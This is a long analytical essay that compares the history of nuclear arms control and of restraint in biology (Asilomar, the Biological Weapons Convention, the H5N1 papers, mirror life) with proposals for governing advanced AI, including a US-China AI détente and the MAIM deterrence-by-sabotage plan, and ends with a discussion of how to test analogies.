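The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 turned this exchange into a general bargain. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, with help from countries that already have it, and the five promise to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament, and any member can leave on three months' notice.

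About 190 states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no member that promised to forgo nuclear weapons has tested one while still in the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty was somewhat less effective than this record suggests, because states determined to have a bomb could stay out. Several members also cheated, including Iraq and Libya. American pressure also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan both gave up weapons programmes after the United States, which they relied on for protection, threatened to reduce its support.

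Four states have given up nuclear weapons they already had. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Its enemies in the region had become less threatening, and the white government was preparing to give up power. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons and had sent them all to Russia by the end of 1996. Ukraine had well over a thousand long-range warheads, but giving them up was a smaller loss than that number suggests because Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine received written assurances about its borders, which Russia broke in 2014 and again in 2022. Other governments may conclude that giving up such weapons is unwise.

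The promise to disarm has held up worst. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that the treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed final document, the third in a row to do so. SIPRI's director called this a blow to the "grand bargain" in which other states forgo nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers move towards disarmament.

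### Treaties between the superpowers

| Agreement | Limits | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles at two sites per side, later one | The United States left in 2002 |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles frozen for five years | Expired in 1977, though both sides kept to it for some years |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles; the United States left in 2019 |
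| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads per side, by the treaty's counting rules | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads per side, with bombers counted as one each | Expired in February 2026 |

Under the 1972 treaty on missile defences, each government agreed to leave most of its own people undefended. The treaty was a response to the security dilemma. If one side could shoot down missiles, the other would fear losing its power to retaliate and would build more missiles. Each side therefore remained able to destroy the other in retaliation, a balance strategists called mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

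SALT I shows that a limit can redirect an arms race without stopping it. It capped launchers but not warheads, so both sides put several warheads on each missile. The number of American long-range warheads more than doubled during the 1970s.

The largest cuts came as the Cold War ended, and treaties produced only some of them. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each announced that he would withdraw most of his country's short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. Better relations made these cuts possible. The treaties helped mainly by letting each side verify that the other was reducing its long-range forces, which made it safer to continue.

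### Locks on the bombs

States also made their own weapons harder to misuse. In 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. The lock, called a permissive action link, blocks a bomb's arming circuit until someone enters a code that higher command holds. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts.

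A government can fit such locks without its rival's consent, which is a great advantage over a treaty. American officials spoke about them in public, hoping the Soviet Union would copy the idea. The military services were less keen, because a lock might delay a launch. American submarines carried missiles without the locks throughout the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the air force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to all zeros, but the air force denied this.

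Locks on nuclear weapons prevent a thief or a disobedient officer from using them. They don't stop a president from ordering a strike, so they strengthen a government's control over its weapons without giving the public any.

### Why has no state used one since 1945?

Deterrence explains much of the restraint between the superpowers. In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both leaders compromised because they feared a nuclear war. Khrushchev removed his missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy secretly agreed to withdraw American ones from Turkey. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, but SIPRI reports that both sides took steps to avoid escalation. Deterrence does not explain why the United States refrained from using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, against enemies that could not have retaliated with their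 own.

Nina Tannenwald, an American political scientist, proposed another explanation in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). She argues that a belief that nuclear weapons are abhorrent grew gradually after Hiroshima, until leaders stopped treating them as an ordinary option. In 1955 Eisenhower could say in public that he saw no reason not to use them "just exactly as you would use a bullet". By the Gulf War of 1991, hardly anyone in Washington seriously proposed using them.

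Some of the cases Tannenwald cites have a simpler military explanation. Four scientists who studied the use of nuclear weapons in Vietnam for the Pentagon in 1966 concluded that it would gain the United States little and might expose American bases to nuclear attack. The taboo may also be weak among the public. In 2015, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would kill 100,000 civilians but spare 20,000 American soldiers. A majority preferred the strike. This doesn't refute Tannenwald's argument, which is mainly about officials, but voters might not insist that a president under pressure show restraint.

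Neither fear of retaliation nor moral revulsion can stop an accident. Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist, argues that luck was also necessary, because in some crises leaders' efforts to stay in control would not have been enough alone. He thinks people who overlook luck become overconfident about managing the next crisis.

| Date | What happened | What prevented an explosion or attack |
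|---|---|---|
| January 1961 | An American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of its arming steps | One switch stayed in the safe position |
| October 1962 | American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine off Cuba, not knowing that it had a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain ordered the torpedo readied | Another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it |
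| November 1979 | An American warning centre's computers mistook training data for a massive Soviet attack | Staff checked satellites and radars and found nothing |
| September 1983 | A Soviet warning system reported five American missiles | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would be much larger and reported a false alarm |

Some of these cases are better evidence for luck than others. In 1979 the checks worked as their designers intended, and so did the switch in North Carolina, though it is alarming that so much depended on that switch. The submarine and Petrov's alarm support Pelopidas better, because the outcome depended on who happened to be there. Even so, Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the warning.

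Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack are weaker evidence of low risk than they seem. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, the probability of avoiding it for all eighty-one years would still be 0.99⁸¹, or 44 percent. At 2 percent a year it would be 19 percent, and at 5 percent less than 2 percent. The record makes a very high annual risk unlikely, but it is consistent with one that is still unacceptably high.

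Deterrence probably did most to stop governments from deliberately attacking a nuclear rival, while the taboo against using nuclear weapons and their limited military value protected countries that had none. Nobody can measure how much luck contributed, but its role weakens the case that governments had the weapons under control.

### Did protest make a difference?

The historian Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against the bomb, credits public protest with much of the restraint. Fallout from tests alarmed people in the 1950s, and researchers in St Louis found rising levels of radioactive strontium in children's milk teeth. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, resumed in 1961 and 1962, and in 1963 signed a treaty against tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree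 on inspections, and they carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Protest had ended the tests whose effects voters could see and measure, but the development of new weapons continued.

In the early 1980s, millions of people in Europe and America marched against new nuclear missiles. In 1981, President Reagan proposed that both sides give up all their missiles of this class, partly in response to the protests, as Wittner persuasively argues. Many officials expected Moscow to refuse, and at first it did. NATO deployed the new missiles in 1983 despite the protests. The proposal became a treaty only after a new Soviet leader, Gorbachev, accepted the idea in 1987.

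### After New START

Arms control agreements mostly followed alarming events. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link and signed the test ban within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, and exporters of nuclear technology agreed on common rules after India's nuclear test. Limits on long-range weapons had to wait until about 1970, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States, because an earlier freeze would have locked in the Soviet disadvantage.

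The last of those limits lapsed when New START expired in February 2026. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, write that no enforceable constraints on nuclear arsenals remain, for the first time since the 1970s. President Putin had offered to keep observing the treaty's central limits while the two sides worked out a new agreement. President Trump turned him down, and his secretary of state called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. Days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Little had come of it by August, when a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in further initiatives (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

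Nothing has replaced the treaty. Trump, Putin and China's Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the three countries, with Britain and France, said the same about nuclear war in a 2022 statement that also named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. The five have held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results. Daryl Kimball, who wrote the article and is a longtime arms control campaigner, wants all five to freeze the size of their forces while Washington and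 Moscow negotiate.

China refuses to join the United States and Russia in talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. SIPRI puts it at about 620 warheads. Even if it passes 1,000 by 2030, it would be only about a quarter the size of the American or Russian military stockpile. Kroenig and Marine cite a projection of 1,500 by 2035 and therefore consider treaties between Washington and Moscow alone inadequate. China is behaving much as the Soviet Union did in the 1960s, so it may not accept serious limits until it feels less far behind. SIPRI expects the number of warheads worldwide to start rising again, as states dismantle old ones more slowly and deploy new ones faster. Britain and France have stopped publishing the size of their arsenals, which will make any increase harder to see.

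### An early détente over AI

The historian Niall Ferguson draws on this period to argue for an agreement between the United States and China on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) compares the American lead in AI with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. His main example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found serious weaknesses in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. He estimated in June that China would not have a comparable model for at least six months, and might fear an American cyberattack in the meantime.

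Ferguson worries that China will act before its position gets worse. It could take control of the waters around Taiwan without invading the island, whose factories make nearly all the most sophisticated chips. Claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwanese imports might be enough if the United States did not dare to resist.

He wants the two governments to skip the decades of danger that came before détente, the easing of tension between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s. They would use their joint dominance of advanced AI to keep models as capable as Mythos from spreading, as the superpowers did with the bomb through the NPT. The American companies would also make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

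Ferguson's argument is weakest on China's motive. He says that the Soviets were not ready to discuss limits until they had caught up, but argues that China needs to talk now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. Stalin was behind and vulnerable in 1946, and he hurried to build a bomb. The American nuclear monopoly was complete then, whereas China is only months behind the best public American AI models, so it may expect to catch up soon and get better terms by waiting.

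Ferguson's proposal to stop the spread of dangerous models has better support in the nuclear record. The superpowers agreed on the NPT four years before they limited their own long-range missiles, because both gained from keeping nuclear weapons away from other states. Washington and Beijing could similarly agree to keep the most dangerous models from criminals and terrorists while still competing with each other. Chinese companies would then have to stop publishing the weights of such models, although publishing weights is one of their main ways of winning users abroad. After his November trip, Trump said he and Xi agreed that AI guardrails were good, but they announced no agreement to create them.

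### Deterrence by sabotage

A more aggressive proposal borrows from the logic of MAD. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The argument of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of one could endanger everybody.
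2. Rivals could not rely on promises of good behaviour, so they would try to stop the project before it succeeded.
3. They could do this fairly easily, by spying, cyberattacks or, in the last resort, bombing data centres that are too large and hot to hide.
4. If every state knows this, none will make a bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the arrangement with the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Just as the superpowers left their cities exposed, states would leave their AI projects open to sabotage. They would also agree on what would provoke an attack, and build data centres away from cities. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes a similar earlier proposal, in which states that had signed an AI agreement would be ready to destroy a "rogue datacenter by airstrike".

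*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by the RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), examined the plan soon after it appeared. Mazarr sums up their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The threat is not believable, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Governments would have no clear threshold for attacking. Each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia" and might start a war by mistake. Rehman and colleagues also point out that a state loses its programme whether it gives in or is attacked, so it might as well carry on.

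Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD because it depends on striking first. The Cold War balance rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, protect and disperse their own, and prepare their societies for harm from AI. He assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one country total dominance.

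Another difficulty is knowing how far a rival has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. Better algorithms had helped DeepSeek succeed with far less computing power than the officials expected, so counting chips would not have revealed its progress. A government could therefore miss a breakthrough, or attack a data centre that only runs ordinary services.

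Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself and would exist without their plan. They say the parallel with MAD was only a teaching aid. Their threshold is "intelligence recursion", when AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. David Abecassis had objected that this stage might last only days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would last months or years according to most projections. They also think a somewhat vague threshold can deter, as vague American warnings against cyberattacks on the power grid seem to have done.

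Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a state near superintelligence would frighten its rivals whatever anyone proposed. But the nuclear record gives little support for great powers threatening to sabotage each other. In 1963 Kennedy's envoy sounded out Khrushchev about action to stop China's bomb. Khrushchev was not interested, the Americans did not attack, and China tested a bomb the next year. Hendrycks and Khoja compare their plan to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and China has hundreds.

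Attacks can also lead a state to hide its programme. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein began a larger secret programme, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the raid strengthened his commitment to the bomb. Covert sabotage has a somewhat better record. Around 2009 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which American and Israeli agencies reportedly built, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's enrichment machines without starting a war, though Iran replaced them within about a year. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to give states time to reach a more stable arrangement, so a delay of about a year would be useful only if Washington and Beijing were already negotiating one.

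## Do other dual-use sciences show the same pattern?

All the evidence so far comes from nuclear weapons, which are unusual because they need rare materials, are very expensive and can destroy a city. The same pattern may not hold for other dangerous sciences. The life sciences are the obvious comparison, because biologists have several times tried to hold back work that might do great harm, and most governments have agreed to ban biological weapons.

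### Recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was working with DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put them there, but he couldn't be sure his staff were safe, so he held off. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how other researchers went ahead, and how scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to act.

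The academy turned to Berg, and in July 1974 he and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore et al., 1974), which asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. According to the National Library of Medicine, many scientists protested, but everyone kept to the pause.

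Time's *Doomsday* likened the 1974 appeal by Berg's group to the physicists' attempt in 1939 to withhold atomic data. Szilard had asked physicists to keep their results secret while they continued their experiments, whereas Berg's group asked scientists to stop experimenting. The group could explain its reasons in a journal because it was not trying to keep a weapon from an enemy. Joliot had feared losing the credit, but the 1974 appeal was signed by the scientists most likely to receive it, including Berg, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who led the field.

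In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, to replace the pause with rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the American research, issued the rules in July 1976. They set a level of protection for each type of experiment according to its supposed danger. The strictest laboratories had airlocks, and some work required bacteria weakened so that perhaps one in 100 million would survive outside.

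NIH could enforce the rules by withholding money, but this gave it no power over private companies. Congress considered several bills and passed none. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard, passed an ordinance in 1977, so the National Library of Medicine is not quite right to say that no state or local proposal became law. Before the ordinance passed, a panel of residents, none of them experts in the field, spent months questioning scientists. The panel allowed the research with a few extra precautions.

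Experience soon suggested that the dangers were minimal. NIH loosened the rules from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. James Watson, one of the eleven signatories, had by then turned against the rules as needless. He seems to have been right about the hazard, but nobody knew that in 1974, and the pause delayed research by a few months. The rules also included a procedure for amending them, as Collingridge advised for a technology whose effects nobody can yet foresee.

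A more lasting criticism is that the scientists kept the discussion to safety. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* gives the meeting's purpose as reviewing progress and dealing with "potential biohazards". That purpose left out whether anyone should alter human genes, who should own the new organisms, and who would profit while others bore the risk. Yet Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, recalled that people at the time also feared altering human evolution. Ownership was already an issue, since Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the pause. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, treats commerce and public health as the two main controversies over gene cloning.

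The narrow agenda can be defended as practical, because four days were enough to agree on safety measures such as airlocks but would not have been enough to settle questions about the human genome. But the agenda also helped scientists keep control of the decision, since safety was the subject on which they could most easily claim the right to decide.

The organisers of the Asilomar meeting explicitly excluded biological warfare from discussion. They thought the topic would cause alarm and said a treaty already covered it, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). The Soviet Union sent three respected scientists to the meeting while planning secret weapons work with the same techniques.

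### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers considered germs slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also saw that further American research might teach poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale.

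The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then greatly enlarged its own weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the programme was inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially worked on medicines and vaccines.

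In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. American intelligence suspected that a weapons plant was the source but could not prove it, and some American scientists found the Soviet story plausible. The best evidence came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

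The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after its rival had quit, which counts against the premise that rivalry forces a state to build. The security dilemma could explain the expansion only if Soviet officials believed the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed this until he toured American sites in December 1991. His account needs some caution because he was explaining his own conduct. If it is accurate, a few such visits in the 1970s could have removed one reason for the programme, though perhaps not the main one.

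Inspectors looking for biological weapons would have had a harder job than the IAEA's, because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons and contains no equivalent of enriched uranium to measure. Negotiators worked on an inspection system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected it, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets. The ban now binds 189 countries but still has no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

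Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) met in August 2026 to prepare for a review conference in 2027, and only five negotiating days remained after that session. They are meant to make recommendations on seven subjects, including compliance and verification. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports progress on a body to follow new science, but deep disagreement about controls on transferring materials and technology.

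### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, created versions that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could cause a human pandemic and what warning signs health officials should look for.

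In December 2011 an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended, for the first time, that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. American biology has no equivalent of the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons, so the journals were free to refuse. In January, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they later extended to about a year.

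Specialists at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February favoured publishing everything. Nobody had found a workable way to share the details with health officials while keeping them from everyone else. The board read revised versions in March and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Fouchier also needed, and got, an export licence from the Dutch government. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June 2012.

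The dispute was mostly about terrorists reading a paper, but the altered viruses already existed and could escape in a laboratory accident whether or not the paper was published. The time to weigh that risk was before anyone paid for the experiments, and American policy slowly moved toward doing so. In March 2012 the government told its agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous agents. In October 2014 it stopped funding experiments likely to make flu and two other viruses more dangerous, and in December 2017 it resumed funding them under a special review. The reviewers saw only a handful of projects, and the rules were tied to federal funding, so they did little about privately funded work. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous research of this kind until officials had written a stricter policy.

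### Mirror life

The most recent attempt at restraint concerns mirror life, which has not been created. Many of life's molecules could take either of two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade both the immune systems of people, animals and plants and the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) quotes their conclusion that mirror organisms "should not be created" unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

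In 1974 Berg's group wanted to wait until somebody evaluated the hazards. The 38 scientists went further and said that mirror life should not be created at all unless new evidence overturns that judgement, which is close to Jonas's rule of giving priority to the bad forecast. Some of them had once worked towards mirror life. *Danger in the mirror*, by the magazine editor Tom Ireland (2026), reports that as recently as 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave 4 million dollars to a team that hoped to build mirror cells.

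Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, find mirror bacteria easier to control than nuclear weapons for two reasons. First, diplomats began discussing atomic control only after Hiroshima, whereas mirror bacteria are probably at least ten years away, though they estimate that a concerted effort costing 500 million to 1 billion dollars might produce them sooner. Second, the bomb gave its owners a strategic advantage, while mirror bacteria seem to offer very little. Their main use would be to manufacture mirror molecules for medicine, which chemists can already make in other ways.

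Acting this early means acting on thin evidence. The biochemist David Perrin, quoted in BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026), doubts that mirror bacteria would get past the immune system, because some mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in animals. He also thinks several common antibiotics would work against them. WHO accepts that a few would, but expects treatment options to be limited. Researchers can test some of these claims without making anything close to a mirror organism, and a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is offering grants for such tests.

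It is harder to agree on which earlier steps to give up. Some scientists want nobody to make a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, while others see it as a useful tool that is a long way from a living cell. Sebastian Oehm, who runs a company working with mirror molecules and favours caution, told BBC Science Focus that "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome". That seems right, but the earlier the line is drawn, the more it rules out research that people have good reasons to do.

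Two years after the warning, there is wide agreement but few binding rules. No one is known to be trying to make a mirror organism. Several American funders refuse to pay for such work, and a UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. Ireland found in February 2026 that major scientific bodies had not adopted a moratorium, and that Britain's main research funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on misuse. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* describes an international group, with co-chairs from the United States, South Africa, Europe and China, that is preparing recommendations. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) was still explaining the basics so that officials could start from the same facts. Some people suggest a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention, but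 the convention currently has no inspectors.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Stage at which people tried restraint | Military value | Cost of entry | Visibility | Number of actors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Secrecy before the first reactor; international control after Hiroshima | Very high | Very high | Large plants and tests; designs easy to hide | One state in 1945, nine now | Arms race, later limits, no use in war since 1945 |
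| Recombinant DNA | Soon after the first experiments | Unclear in 1974 | Low | Low, but most researchers published and needed public money | A small but growing field | Pause kept, rules made and then relaxed |
| Biological weapons | After states had built them | Low in Washington's view, high in Moscow's | Far below nuclear weapons | Low, since medicine uses similar plants | A few state programmes | Ban, with large-scale Soviet cheating |
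| H5N1 papers | After the experiments, before publication | Low, since a pandemic would also hit the attacker | Moderate | Low until the teams announced their results | A few dozen specialists | Full publication, a year's pause, patchy review |
| Mirror life | At least a decade before it is feasible | None obvious | Perhaps 500 million to 1 billion dollars | Uncertain | None known | No known attempt, no binding ban |
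| AI | With capable models already in wide use | High | Very high to train a frontier model, low to run a small open-weight one | Large data centres; software and copied weights easy to hide | A few frontier developers, over a billion users | Undecided |

Low military value is more closely associated with restraint than any other factor in the table. The best evidence is the two superpowers' treatment of biological weapons, because both had signed the same treaty. Washington thought biological weapons added little to its nuclear arsenal and gave them up, while Moscow saw a use for them and kept its programme. The comparison is imperfect, since a programme of tens of thousands of people would have been harder to hide in the United States, with its Congress and press.

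Acting early seems to help less than one might expect. Szilard began before anyone had built a reactor, and the knowledge still spread. The biologists of 1974 acted later in the life of their technology and did better. NIH also funded most of their work and wanted it to be safe, so it could turn a promise among scientists into a condition of their grants, whereas the Manhattan Project's funder was the government that wanted the bomb. Funders may have similar control over mirror life if creating it really takes hundreds of millions of dollars.

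A small field makes agreement easier. In a case study of Asilomar, Grace considers the field's size as one circumstance that may have mattered. But nuclear physics was also a small field in 1939, and one laboratory in Paris was enough to break the pact.

Five histories are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. If each of the table's five conditions could only be favourable or unfavourable, they would combine in 32 ways, and five cases can cover at most five. The cases also aren't independent, since the Soviet weapons programme used the techniques that Asilomar had set out to make safe. Historians can study only the cases they know about, and a biologist who quietly drops a dangerous idea leaves little trace, as does a secret programme from which nobody defects. Recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly harmless, so its history doesn't show what would have happened if someone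 had broken the pause with a dangerous organism. Mirror life can't yet count as a success, because nobody could have made it by now even without the warning.

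## Where does the comparison with AI hold, and where does it fail?

Nuclear history is evidence about AI only if the two technologies are alike in the ways that matter. The argument that people will be unable to hold advanced AI to moral limits has this likeness as its last premise, and people who cite the bomb often take it for granted.

### How to test an analogy

In an argument from analogy, we know that two things are alike in some ways and that one has a further property, and we conclude that the other probably has it too. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued this way for life on other planets, since they orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the earth does.

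The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes attempts to tell good analogies from bad ones. John Maynard Keynes sorted the properties of the two things being compared into shared, differing and unsettled ones. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set such properties side by side in a two-column table and proposed conditions for drawing a conclusion from them. The two conditions that matter most here are that the inferred property must be causally connected to the shared ones, and that the two things must not differ in anything essential to that connection. Reid's argument for life on other planets does badly on this test, because orbiting a star does not by itself produce life.

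Counting the similarities between AI and the nuclear arms race does not help much in judging the comparison. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "the same colour as" and "the same length as" follow the same logical rules. Yet swans of the same colour often gather in groups, and nobody would expect lines of the same length to do so.

One common inference from nuclear history fails Hesse's conditions, and another meets them much better. The bomb stayed in a few hands largely because fissile material is scarce. No such scarcity stops anyone from copying a model's weights, so the inference some people draw, that powerful AI will also stay in a few hands, fails however many other similarities there are. Others expect China to reject any agreement that locks in an American lead, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. This inference is much better because Moscow feared being held permanently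 behind, and a government can have that fear whether the technology depends on uranium or on chips.

The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May taught a plainer method at Harvard and published it in 1986 as *Thinking in Time*. They wanted to help policymakers use history well because, as The Good Men Project notes, policymakers will draw on analogies regardless. *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011) recommends listing the similarities and differences between the past case and the present one, and only then asking what follows. It also recommends doing this with several past cases.

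One of Neustadt and May's examples was the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier at a New Jersey army base died of a flu that seemed related to the virus of 1918, which had killed tens of millions. The government vaccinated more than 40 million Americans against an epidemic that never came. A list of differences would have shown that only one person had died and that doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that killed many flu patients in 1918.

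### Forty-three studies of AI and the bomb

Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language studies, then followed up their references. She kept works that drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory and made recommendations about AI. The 43 she found deal with four problems:

- How to govern a powerful technology in its early years. Ord's study of wartime secrecy belongs here, as does Zaidi and Dafoe's of the Baruch Plan.
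- How to manage rivalry between states. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), modelled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, would have member states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and restrict essential supplies to states that stay out.
- What international institutions to build, above all an "IAEA for AI".
- How to regulate safety within one country. Some scholars borrow from nuclear liability law, which makes a plant's operator pay for an accident up to a limit and often requires insurance.

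Hatz finds the writers on domestic safety quite optimistic. Most of those who discuss an IAEA for AI stress the model's limits.

Critics say that AI and nuclear technology differ too much for the comparison to be useful. Hatz replies that it is useful even without close similarity. It supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry, such as deterrence, helps identify policies that will not work, and makes ambitious proposals respectable because governments once discussed equally ambitious ones.

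The psychologist Dedre Gentner's account of analogy supports applying nuclear concepts to AI. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as carrying a system of relations from one set of things to another, which need not be alike. The security dilemma is such a relation, and it can hold between two owners of data centres as well as between two owners of missiles. But a borrowed concept can also hide a difference. The name MAIM, for deterrence by sabotage, recalls the Cold War's MAD, although the plan reverses MAD's logic.

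A nuclear precedent must resemble AI more closely than Hatz suggests to serve as a warning. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for example, is a warning about AI only if today's governments would react roughly as Stalin's did. Hatz is right that discovering why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is a lesson in itself. But people discover this mostly by studying AI, and the discovery is useful mainly because somebody had proposed copying the policy.

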